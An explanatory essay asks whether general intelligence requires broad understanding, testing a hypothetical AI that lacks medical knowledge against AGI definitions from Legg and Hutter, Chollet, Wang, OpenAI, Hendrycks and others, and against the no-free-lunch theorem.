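# Whether general intelligence requires broad rather than selective understanding

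## What does it mean for a system to understand some domains and not others?

General intelligence is the ability to perform well, or to learn to perform well, across many different kinds of task. Humans are the usual example, and no human understands everything, so general intelligence is evidently compatible with some ignorance. It is less clear how much ignorance, and of what. An artificial system might reason carefully, write well and do good work in physics, chemistry and engineering, but understand no medicine. It could design a pump and work out the flow through it, but could only guess why a patient with a failing heart has swollen ankles. Is this a generally intelligent system with a gap in its understanding, or a capable system that falls short of general intelligence?

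Most educated adults know little medicine, and nobody doubts their intelligence because of it. But they do know that germs cause infections, that a fever means something is wrong, and that a large enough dose of almost any drug is dangerous. The system in the example lacks even this basic knowledge, because somebody chose to make it that way.

### General intelligence, AGI and g

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general intelligence, usually measured against that of humans. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the term caught on among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s, partly in reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Some researchers thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks and forgotten their original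 goal of building a broadly capable machine. The term has since been defined in many ways, and no definition is generally accepted.

For the medicine example, the most important disagreement is whether intelligence consists in having skills or in acquiring them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces both ideas to the founders of the field. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as the science of getting machines to do what would take intelligence if people did it, a definition based on skills the machine already has. A definition that goes back to John McCarthy instead requires machines to do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. Chollet sides with acquisition. He argues that skill at a given task proves little about intelligence, because engineers can produce as much of it as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

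Definitions of AGI also differ in scope. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts them by whether the system must do tasks or learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. These differences affect how to judge a system that doesn't understand medicine. Its current lack of medical skill counts against it if intelligence is a stock of skills, but may not matter if intelligence is the ability to learn and the system could learn medicine given the chance.

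Psychologists study general intelligence by comparing people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical factor that summarises this tendency. It describes differences between people rather than the contents of any one mind. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which Chollet describes as the dominant theory of human cognitive abilities, arranges those abilities on three levels, with *g* at the top and many narrow skills at the bottom. Between them are broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is what they have already learned. Medical knowledge would belong to crystallised intelligence, well below *g*. However, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, because different problems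 need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict with each other.

### Why understanding is more than stored facts

A domain is a body of related tasks and knowledge, such as medicine, arithmetic or human psychology. Here, understanding a domain means having concepts of it that support explanation, prediction and inference in new cases. Someone who has memorised a medical dictionary can repeat many true sentences about the heart and still be unable to help a patient with swollen ankles.

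Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use two examples to distinguish facts from concepts. Abraham Lincoln's birth year, 1809, is a fact, and no general rule follows from it. Haiku is a concept, and someone who has it can tell whether a poem they have never read is a haiku. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe human concepts as internal models that include knowledge of causes and let people generalise, work out what would have happened otherwise and explain themselves to others. They illustrate this with the history of astronomy, from Ptolemy's epicycles through Kepler's ellipses to Newton's gravity. Ptolemy's system predicted the planets' movements fairly well, so prediction alone is not enough for understanding. Newton added a short account of why the planets move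 as they do, which also explained why apples fall.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding in language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. A model has a concept when it links many different descriptions of one thing to a single internal representation. It grasps a fact when it connects two such representations, such as those of Michael Jordan and basketball. It grasps a principle when it replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them all. On this account, grasping a fact requires having the concepts it connects. A system with no concept of a kidney can store the sentence "the kidneys filter the blood", but it is hard to see how it could grasp the fact.

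This suggests a behavioural test in which we ask the system to explain a case it cannot have seen before, predict what would change if some detail were different, and infer something the description leaves out. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses an experiment of roughly this kind, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Lindsey's team described a woman thirty weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which one further symptom to check for. Its first choice was visual disturbances and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt did not name.

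A right answer could still come from word association, so the experimenters looked inside the model. They found a representation of preeclampsia linking the symptoms in the prompt to those in the answer. When they suppressed it, the model's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. This is good evidence that the model used the concept to reach its answer, though only for one inference in one model, and Queloz and Beckmann claim no more than local trust on that basis.

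Tests of a machine's understanding should ask for several kinds of answer, although one is often enough for a person. Someone who can define a haiku correctly can nearly always recognise one, and someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. To check whether language models behave like this, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Yet where a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed about 40% of the tasks of producing an example and about 40% of the tasks of editing one. When it had to say whether an example was genuine, it made a little over half as many errors as a coin toss would. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are out of date, but the results still show that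 a machine can define a concept flawlessly without having the competence such a definition signals in a person.

An exam score can mislead in the same way. Mitchell and Krakauer recall that BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of everyday argument. Researchers then found that it could pick the correct answers using clues such as the word "not". When they removed those clues, BERT did no better than chance. So a decent score on a medical quiz would not show that the system in the example understands medicine. Anyone who claims to have built such a system would need to test it on a wide range of unfamiliar cases to show that it doesn't understand medicine.

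### The dispute over whether language models understand anything

Some people will object that no language model understands any domain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds the field still deeply divided on this. It describes Stevan Harnad's 1990 argument, which compares a system that has only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to more words and never to a thing. *Language writ large* likewise holds that language models lack sensorimotor grounding, which connects words to the world through the body and senses.

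On the other side, Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reply that a simple training objective does not rule out complicated thought. Evolution's objectives are just survival and reproduction, yet they produced territory and friendship. They also complain that sceptics treat understanding as all or nothing, then infer from a few failures that there is none. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position, crediting current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, but not the kind that depends on having a body and learning continuously. Surveys do not settle much. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey in which 480 language-processing researchers split 51 to 49 on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. On the separate question of intelligence,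 about 71% of respondents in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) did not consider the systems of the time intelligent.

The medicine example does not depend on how this dispute is settled. It concerns a difference between domains within one system, and a sceptic can describe that difference without using the word "understanding". The sceptic can say that the system has whatever makes it reliable on unfamiliar problems in chemistry, but lacks the same thing in medicine. Queloz and Beckmann would say that the sceptic has then conceded the point. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis has to tell whether its pattern-matching follows the causes of disease or the wording of textbooks, and in their view this is the old distinction between understanding and parroting under a new name. Whether or not they are right, the difference between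 the two domains is real and testable.

### Four limitations that look alike from outside

Suppose the system scores zero on a medical exam. There are at least four explanations, and they have very different consequences.

A system that does not understand a domain may be missing facts. A doctor who has spent five years on a remote island does not know the new drugs, but she knows what a drug is, what a dose does and why side effects occur. If she reads the leaflets, she will catch up over a weekend.

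It may be missing concepts, like the system in the example. The leaflet then helps much less, because the system can repeat the words but cannot use them. In the preeclampsia experiment, with the concept suppressed, the model offered the next best diagnosis without indicating that it lacked the knowledge to answer. Suppressing a concept temporarily is not the same as never having learned it, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a system without a concept may give confident answers based on whatever related concepts it has.

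A system may not understand a domain because something prevents it from learning. This limitation concerns what the system can come to understand rather than what it understands now. For example, two systems may be equally ignorant of medicine, but when both are given the same textbook, only one learns from it.

A system may also fail a medical exam because it refuses to answer, even though it understands medicine well. Many AI products decline certain requests, and on an exam a refusal gets the same mark as not knowing the answer. But a system that refuses still has the understanding and can use it in a related task, such as writing a novel in which a character falls ill in a medically plausible way. Someone who gets around the refusal can also obtain the medical knowledge. Whatever its merits as a safeguard, refusal therefore does not produce a system that lacks understanding of a domain.

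### Learnable and enforced gaps

A gap is a domain that a system does not understand although it is capable elsewhere. The gap is learnable if the system could close it given the material. A tax lawyer who never studied biology has a learnable gap in medicine, because they could still train as a doctor. So does a language model whose developers removed medical text from its training data (pretraining data filtering) if it can learn medicine from a textbook in its prompt or from further training.

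An enforced gap is one that something prevents the system from closing, even when it has the material to learn from. The nearest human case is probably severe dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers that can persist through years of good teaching in a person who otherwise learns quickly. The word "enforced" fits a little awkwardly here, since nobody imposes dyscalculia on anyone. A model would have an enforced gap if its developers filtered medical text out of its training data, forbade all further training on medicine, and installed a screen that strips medical passages from whatever the model reads. It would then learn nothing from a medical textbook. Filtering the training data alone would create the gap but would not stop the model from closing it later.

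A developer may want to leave a gap in a system's understanding to prevent misuse, since a model that does not understand how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot teach anybody to do it. The developer may also want to prevent manipulation, since a system with no good model of how people think should be less able to deceive or steer them.

### Three meanings of "requires"

The claim that general intelligence requires broad understanding can mean three things, which are easy to confuse. One is that breadth is part of the definition of general intelligence, just as swimming is part of the definition of a triathlon. On this reading, a system that doesn't understand medicine fails to qualify, however clever it is. We can settle whether this is true by looking at the definitions of general intelligence and asking which of them are worth using.

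Running a marathon requires a healthy heart because of how bodies work, not because of what the words mean. Minds might need broad understanding in the same way. Perhaps reasoning in one domain depends on understanding others, so that removing a system's understanding of medicine would damage its understanding of biology, then of statistics, and eventually its general judgement. The evidence on this comes from people who don't understand some domain and from models trained without one.

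Another question is whether engineers can build a system that doesn't understand medicine and keep it that way. Even if a definition of general intelligence allows this gap and the system's other abilities don't depend on medicine, the project could fail if the system is good enough at chemistry and biology to work out medicine for itself. Conversely, engineers might build a stable, useful system that lacks an understanding of medicine, but it might not count as generally intelligent under the favoured definition.

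## Which definitions of artificial general intelligence allow a missing domain?

If breadth is part of what "general intelligence" means, the wording of the definitions should show whether a system that doesn't understand medicine qualifies. It helps to apply each definition to two versions of the system. The learnable version could still learn medicine from a textbook, while a screen and a ban on further training prevent the enforced version from ever learning it.

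Whether a definition allows a missing domain depends largely on two distinctions that Goldfeder and colleagues draw, one between learning tasks and doing them and the other between wider and narrower scopes. Under a definition based on learning, a gap the system could learn to fill is usually harmless, while an enforced gap is a defect. Under a definition based on performance, the two gaps look the same because neither system can do medicine today. The answer then depends on scope, especially on whether the system must do most tasks or all of them.

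### What a gap costs in Legg and Hutter's formula

The most mathematical definition comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever supplies the observations and rewards, such as a board game, a stock market or a hospital. The agent's intelligence is

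$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment in $E$, the set of all environments that a computer program could produce. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments get larger weights. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

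Suppose there are only four environments, and their shortest programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. These are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. An agent scores 1 if it collects the full reward in every environment, 0.875 if it collects nothing in only the last one, and 0.5 if it collects nothing in only the first.

How much a gap lowers the score therefore depends on how simple the environment is, regardless of its importance to people. If the first environment is a game of guessing whether a light will come on and the last is a hospital, an agent that is useless in the hospital scores 0.875, while an agent that runs the hospital perfectly but cannot learn the light game scores 0.5. A real hospital would presumably weigh far less than an eighth. The laws of physics may have a short program, but picking out one hospital and its patients from everything physics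 allows would take many more bits.

That conclusion depends on the programming language, however. In a language with a built-in command for "hospital", the hospital would have the 1-bit program and the light game a longer one, and failing in the hospital would lose half the score. Changing the language changes $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can easily be large enough to reverse the order of two environments like these. No procedure can compute $K$ for every environment either, so nobody can work out the exact penalty that the formula assigns to not understanding medicine.

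The formula distinguishes a learnable gap from an enforced one. Because $V$ covers the agent's whole time in an environment, an agent that starts out ignorant loses only the rewards it misses while learning. If the learnable version collects 0.9 of the possible reward in the hospital, its total is 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.9875. The enforced version stays at 0.875, so its gap lowers the total by ten times as much. Neither gap disqualifies the system, because the formula sets no minimum score.

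Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes it as able to learn any computable pattern without built-in knowledge of particular domains. The most intelligent agent possible under this definition would therefore start out knowing nothing about any domain, including medicine, chemistry and English, but could learn each one.

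AIXI also needs unlimited computing power, so no one can build it. Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to bring limits on resources into the definition of intelligence. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, explicit or not, and that people don't regard trying every possibility and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no system with finite resources could be strong across so many environments. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem doesn't directly refute Legg and Hutter's definition, because it weighs all problems equally and their formula does not. Goldfeder and colleagues also make a simpler and better argument, that a system spreading finite energy over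 infinitely many tasks has almost none for each one. If that is right, every system anyone could build has gaps, and a definition that allowed no gaps would exclude all of those systems.

### Definitions based on learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks. His measure accounts for the system's built-in knowledge, the amount of practice it had, and how far the test differs from that practice. If two systems get the same mark on a medical exam, the one that needed less material and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent by this measure. A mark of zero shows very little about a system that has never read any medicine. Giving it the textbook and measuring how quickly it improves would be informative. Medicine is in one respect an unusually good subject for testing this system, because it cannot have memorised the answers.

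Chollet's 2019 paper also ranks systems by how far they generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position does not generalise. An image classifier generalises locally, to new pictures of the kinds it was trained on. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that are only abstractly similar to anything the system has met. Humans do this, and Chollet uses the range of tasks humans can do as the practical scope for measuring it.

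A system with the learnable gap can still achieve extreme generalisation, and learning medicine from scratch would be an impressive example of it. A system with the enforced gap cannot generalise to medicine. Whether this lowers its score depends on the scope of the measurement. The system is less general than a person if the scope is everything humans can learn, but it loses nothing if the scope excludes medicine. Chollet's definition permits that exclusion, but whoever does the measuring must state it.

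Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best-known attempt to test this kind of learning. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in small game-like environments without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. A high score is good evidence that a system can work out how to act in a small, unfamiliar environment.

Such a score would show nothing about medicine, because the puzzles are designed to require no specialised knowledge. The learnable and enforced versions of the system could both get full marks. The puzzles also don't test whether a system can build up a large body of connected concepts from books, as a medical student must.

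Wang's definition is the strictest about enforced gaps. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. If a system already has a procedure that solves a problem perfectly, its knowledge of that problem is sufficient and it only has to compute, so it needs intelligence only for other problems. Wang also requires the system to have finite processing capacity, to work in real time, with new tasks arriving at any moment and under time pressure, and to be open to whatever comes. Under these conditions, not yet understanding medicine is normal, because an intelligent system always has something it doesn't know.

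The enforced version fails the openness condition. In Wang's account, a system may be limited in the signals it can sense or the languages it can process, but not in what people may tell it or ask it to do. A system that cannot hear a lecture on the heart because it has no microphone is limited in form, whereas a screen that identifies a passage as medical and then discards it restricts content. *Intelligence under restriction*, a shorter statement of the same theory, mentions that most existing AI systems have some restriction of this sort, because they can recognise certain information, such as conflicting information, but cannot accept it.

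Under Wang's definition, the developers could not get around this by having the system accept only tasks within its abilities. Wang considers this strategy when discussing bounded rationality, a theory by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon that also assumes limited knowledge. Bounded rationality would let a system decline tasks it cannot do, but Wang's definition requires the system to respond reasonably to tasks beyond its current skills.

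Wang counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, even if the attempt goes badly. A person with severe dyscalculia who works hard at arithmetic and makes no progress would therefore still meet the definition. The enforced version, however, is prevented from trying. Wang also treats intelligence as a matter of degree, and allows that animals and early AI systems may follow its principles only in part. The enforced version is probably best described as partly intelligent in Wang's sense, with one subject in which it doesn't adapt at all.

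*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role in Wang's definition, since people consider it when they judge animals and human experts. With that change, even a missing domain that the system could learn would count slightly against it until the system learned it.

One could defend the enforced version by arguing that the screen is not part of the system. A prisoner does not become less intelligent because the prison library has no medical books, and the model behind the screen may learn as well as the one without it. If so, it has the ability that Chollet measures and lacks only the chance to use it. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but a weaker defence of the product people use, which is the model and the screen together and still cannot learn medicine. It also implies that the safeguard is only as strong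 as the screen. The defence would fail if the developers had instead altered the model so that medical text made no lasting difference to it, because the ability itself would then be missing.

Goldfeder and colleagues define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and to take on useful tasks that humans cannot do. They want it to replace AGI as the field's goal, partly because they deny that humans are general. They also prefer definitions based on learning because these have an obvious measure, the speed at which a system adapts to a new task. For example, one could time how long a system took to qualify as a doctor.

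Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation, and their definition allows a system to leave out medicine as long as it could still learn medicine when needed. A system that is prevented from learning medicine does not qualify, because medicine is important and the system could never learn to exceed humans at it.

### Definitions based on performance

OpenAI's charter, the company's statement of its mission, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Health care is far less than half of all paid work in every country, so a system could be useless at it and still qualify. Some jobs outside health care also require medical knowledge. A cook has to prevent food poisoning, a site manager has to recognise heatstroke, and a lawyer in an injury case has to read the medical reports. Even with these jobs included, the work a system would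 do badly without medical knowledge probably wouldn't reach half of the economy. The charter's definition therefore allows a system to lack medical knowledge, whether or not it could ever acquire it.

The word "most" in OpenAI's definition would allow a system to fail at medicine, teaching and law together and still qualify if it was good enough at other work. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson avoided a cut-off in his 2005 "employment test", which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A medical gap would lower a system's score on that test but wouldn't disqualify it. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody can properly assess OpenAI's definition, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. The definition is also ambiguous, because "most work" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, although medicine makes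 up less than half of the total by any of these measures.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2024) separates the breadth of a system's abilities from its level of performance. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To count as "Competent", it must match the median skilled adult on most tasks. The higher levels require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and finally performance above that of every human. The learnable version could be a Competent AGI, since medicine is a small part of "most tasks". The enforced version could probably be one too. The only doubt is whether it meets the requirement to learn new skills, since it can learn them everywhere except in medicine. Because the levels measure performance, a system could rise through them by getting better at what it can already do, without closing the gap.

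Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat breadth as a matter of degree and propose five grades of generality, above a null grade for systems that can do nothing in any domain. A system in the first grade masters one task. A system in the second masters a group of closely related tasks, and one in the third works across domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as language and logic. They place AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in the first grade, Waymo's self-driving cars in the second, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, in the third.

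A system in the fourth grade, the second highest, operates successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains. A system in the fifth, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call "fully general", can do every human cognitive task in every domain. A system that understands everything except medicine therefore belongs in the fourth grade, whether or not it could learn medicine. It could move up by learning medicine, unless the gap is enforced. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that new tools can change how a system should be classified, so a system given access to a medical library might need to be reassessed.

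Full generality would be a poor definition of general intelligence because no human has it. Nobody can do all of surgery planning, patent law, Mandarin poetry and algebraic topology. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer full generality only as the fifth and highest grade on a scale for regulators. Wang argues that any definition of intelligence must at least apply to an ordinary person, because the concept came from human intelligence. By that standard, a definition that excluded every system with a missing domain would be too narrow.

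Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has used a slightly looser definition. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as saying that AGI "should be able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The words "pretty much" allow a few odd failures, but probably not failure in a subject as large as medicine. If "humans" means humans collectively, the system needs doctors' skills as well as everyone else's, and neither version qualifies today. If it means a typical person, the system needs only as much medicine as a typical person has. Whether a system qualifies depends more on which reading is used than on the difference between "most" and "pretty much any".

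### Where medicine falls in a ten-part test

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that at least equals an individual well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. They explicitly do not mean the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults. To make the definition measurable, they adapt the tests that psychologists use on people, with categories taken from CHC theory. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop that theory, is a co-author.

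The result is an "AGI score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% signifies AGI. It has ten parts worth 10% each. Hendrycks and colleagues call these parts cognitive domains, but most are abilities such as working memory, rather than subjects such as medicine. They scored two models:

| Part of the test (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
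| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, working out what others think | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has newly learned | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently and without invention | 4% | 4% |
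| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for these two models but no later ones. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score of 57% is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. But for the medicine example, the test's rules matter more than the scores.

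Medical knowledge would come under general knowledge, where science is worth 2%. A system earns 1% for proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and the full 2% for proficiency in two. It can show proficiency by, for example, getting the top mark in an Advanced Placement exam, which American secondary-school students take for college credit. Hendrycks and colleagues cap the score at two subjects because they want to test for a fair amount of scientific knowledge without requiring every subject. There is no medical exam. A system that did well in physics and chemistry would get full marks for science even if it knew no biology or medicine.

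A system with a gap in its knowledge of health might also lose points in other areas. Writing is scored for clarity and organisation, though one sample task, a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise, would be awkward for a system that doesn't know what exercise does to the heart. Social science includes psychology, where a sample question asks which part of the brain is most associated with fear, but here too any two of the five subjects earn full marks. The system is most likely to lose points on common sense. The sample questions there concern dropped bottles, boarding an aeroplane and whether a sandwich takes longer than a loaf of bread, but another asks whether people would be angry at someone who burned children for fun, which requires knowing that burns hurt. The pass marks on the two datasets used for common sense are 85% and 80%, so a system could get some questions about health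 wrong and still pass, and it would lose 2% if it failed.

The enforced version would probably do just as well. The test measures learning under long-term memory storage, but it uses everyday material, such as a grocery list, the plot of a film or an accounting format discussed earlier in the week. A system that could remember all this but retain nothing about medicine would lose no points on these examples, though one that could retain nothing new would lose the whole 10% allotted to this part. Hendrycks and colleagues consider that deficit crippling, however high the total, and recommend publishing a system's scores on all ten parts alongside its total.

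So the system in the example might well score 100%. Yet it would not match a well-educated adult, because it lacks basic medical knowledge that such an adult has. The paper describes general knowledge as what most well-educated people know or have at least come across, which includes this medical knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their knowledge tests are selective. They also present the framework as a set of tasks that examiners can supplement with the best tests available, so an examiner could add questions about first aid. One examiner might then pass the system and another fail it, even though both followed the framework correctly.

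If a system's score conflicts with the definition, the definition should take precedence, because the score only measures whether a system meets it. A system with no medical knowledge therefore narrowly fails to be an AGI. It would pass if it had the everyday medical knowledge of an educated adult and lacked only what doctors learn in training, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude specialised professional knowledge. A developer could therefore withhold dangerous medical expertise from a system that still meets the definition, provided the system kept the basics.

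Hendrycks and colleagues similarly separate AGI from "pandemic AI", which they define as AI that can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Pandemic AI may arrive before or after AGI, so by their definition an AGI does not need to know how to make a pathogen.

### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each definition to a system that is highly capable in other domains but does not understand even basic medicine. In the enforced column, "system" means the whole product, including the screen.

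| Definition | Learn or do | Scope | Learnable gap | Enforced gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do, over a lifetime that includes learning | All computable environments | Lowers the score slightly | Lowers the score more; no pass mark to miss |
| Chollet | Learn | A stated scope, usually what humans can learn | Allowed | Counts against the system if the scope includes medicine |
| Wang | Learn | Any task or information in an acceptable form | Allowed, and normal | Breaks the openness condition |
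| Goldfeder and colleagues, superhuman adaptable intelligence | Learn | Anything important | Allowed | Not allowed |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Most economically valuable work | Allowed | Allowed |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Do, including learning new skills | Most non-physical tasks | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, fourth grade | Do | Most human cognitive domains | Allowed | Allowed |
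| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, fifth grade | Do | All human cognitive tasks | Not allowed until closed | Not allowed |
| Hassabis | Do | Pretty much any human cognitive task | Probably not allowed until closed | Probably not allowed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, as worded | Do | What a well-educated adult can do | Not allowed until the system learns the basics | Not allowed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, as scored | Do | Ten equally weighted abilities | Probably costs nothing; at most about 2% | Probably costs nothing; at most about 2% |

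## How much breadth is enough, and can strength elsewhere make up for a gap?

The no-free-lunch theorem limits how broad any system's competence can be. It applies to any learner that uses solved cases to guess the answers to new ones. All such learners do equally well on unseen cases when their mistakes are averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version, for optimisation, in 1997. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the theorem to argue against the popular idea that an AGI is a system that can learn any task from data.

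Three inputs are enough to see why the theorem holds. Call them A, B and C, and give each one a label, yes or no. There are eight ways to do this, and each is a possible "function" for the learner to discover. The learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner copies B's label and another reverses it:

| A (seen) | B (seen) | C (to guess) | Copy B's label | Reverse B's label |
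|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Both learners are right four times out of eight, and so is any other learner. Whatever labels a learner sees for A and B, exactly two functions fit them, one that gives yes for C and one that gives no, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. A learner that guesses at random is also right half the time on average.

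The theorem gives all eight functions equal weight, but in the real world some are more common than others. Suppose A, B and C are a low, a medium and a high dose of a drug, each labeled yes or no for whether it makes people sick. For most drugs, the answer changes at most once as the dose goes up. That removes two functions, yes-no-yes and no-yes-no, and leaves six. Copying B's label is now right in four of the six cases, and reversing it is right in only two.

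Most problems people care about have this kind of structure. Similar cases tend to have similar answers, and the same chemistry applies in a beaker and in a kidney. A learner whose assumptions fit this structure can do well in many subjects. The same assumptions make it do badly on patternless problems, but nobody will ask it to solve those. So the theorem rules out universal competence, but not a system that can learn everything humans study. It also gives no particular reason to leave out medicine, since medicine has much the same structure as biology and chemistry.

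Majumdar adds a second limit. Taken literally, "any task" includes problems that no program can solve, such as deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop running. Restricting the tasks avoids this, but then the restriction determines what the definition means. That seems right, and it means that any argument about general intelligence must partly be about which tasks should count.

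### Are humans general?

In December 2025, some of the best-known people in AI had this argument in public. On one side was Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a co-author of the paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues set out his side at length. They say that people who call humans general usually mean either that an educated adult can do a wide range of tasks or that humanity can specialise in any task it likes, and they reject both.

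One argument holds that human intelligence is less general than people think. An average adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom the argument takes to be the best human chess player of all time, is superb only compared with other people, and it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better than he ever will. According to this argument, evolution made humans good at what mattered for survival, such as seeing and moving around, and humans mistake this for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

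Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. In Goldfeder and colleagues' account of the reply, universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and nobody claims that humans can do this. General intelligence, in the same account, is the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis and Musk say the brain has this ability because it is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.

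LeCun's side answers that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, but argue that even if it is, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

Humans can't represent most functions, but they might still be able to learn nearly every function that comes up. Say a doctor diagnoses a disease from sixty findings, each present or absent. There are over a billion billion combinations, so no doctor could learn a table that gave an arbitrary diagnosis for each. It would have far more rows than a human brain has connections (something like a hundred trillion). But almost all such tables are patternless, and no disease works that way.

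The chess example has a similar weakness, because people wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a web page accompanying the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this kind of case with animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although their ancestors weren't selected for either. That is good evidence of a broad ability to solve problems, but not of an unlimited one. The ability also belongs more to societies with engineers and libraries than to any single person.

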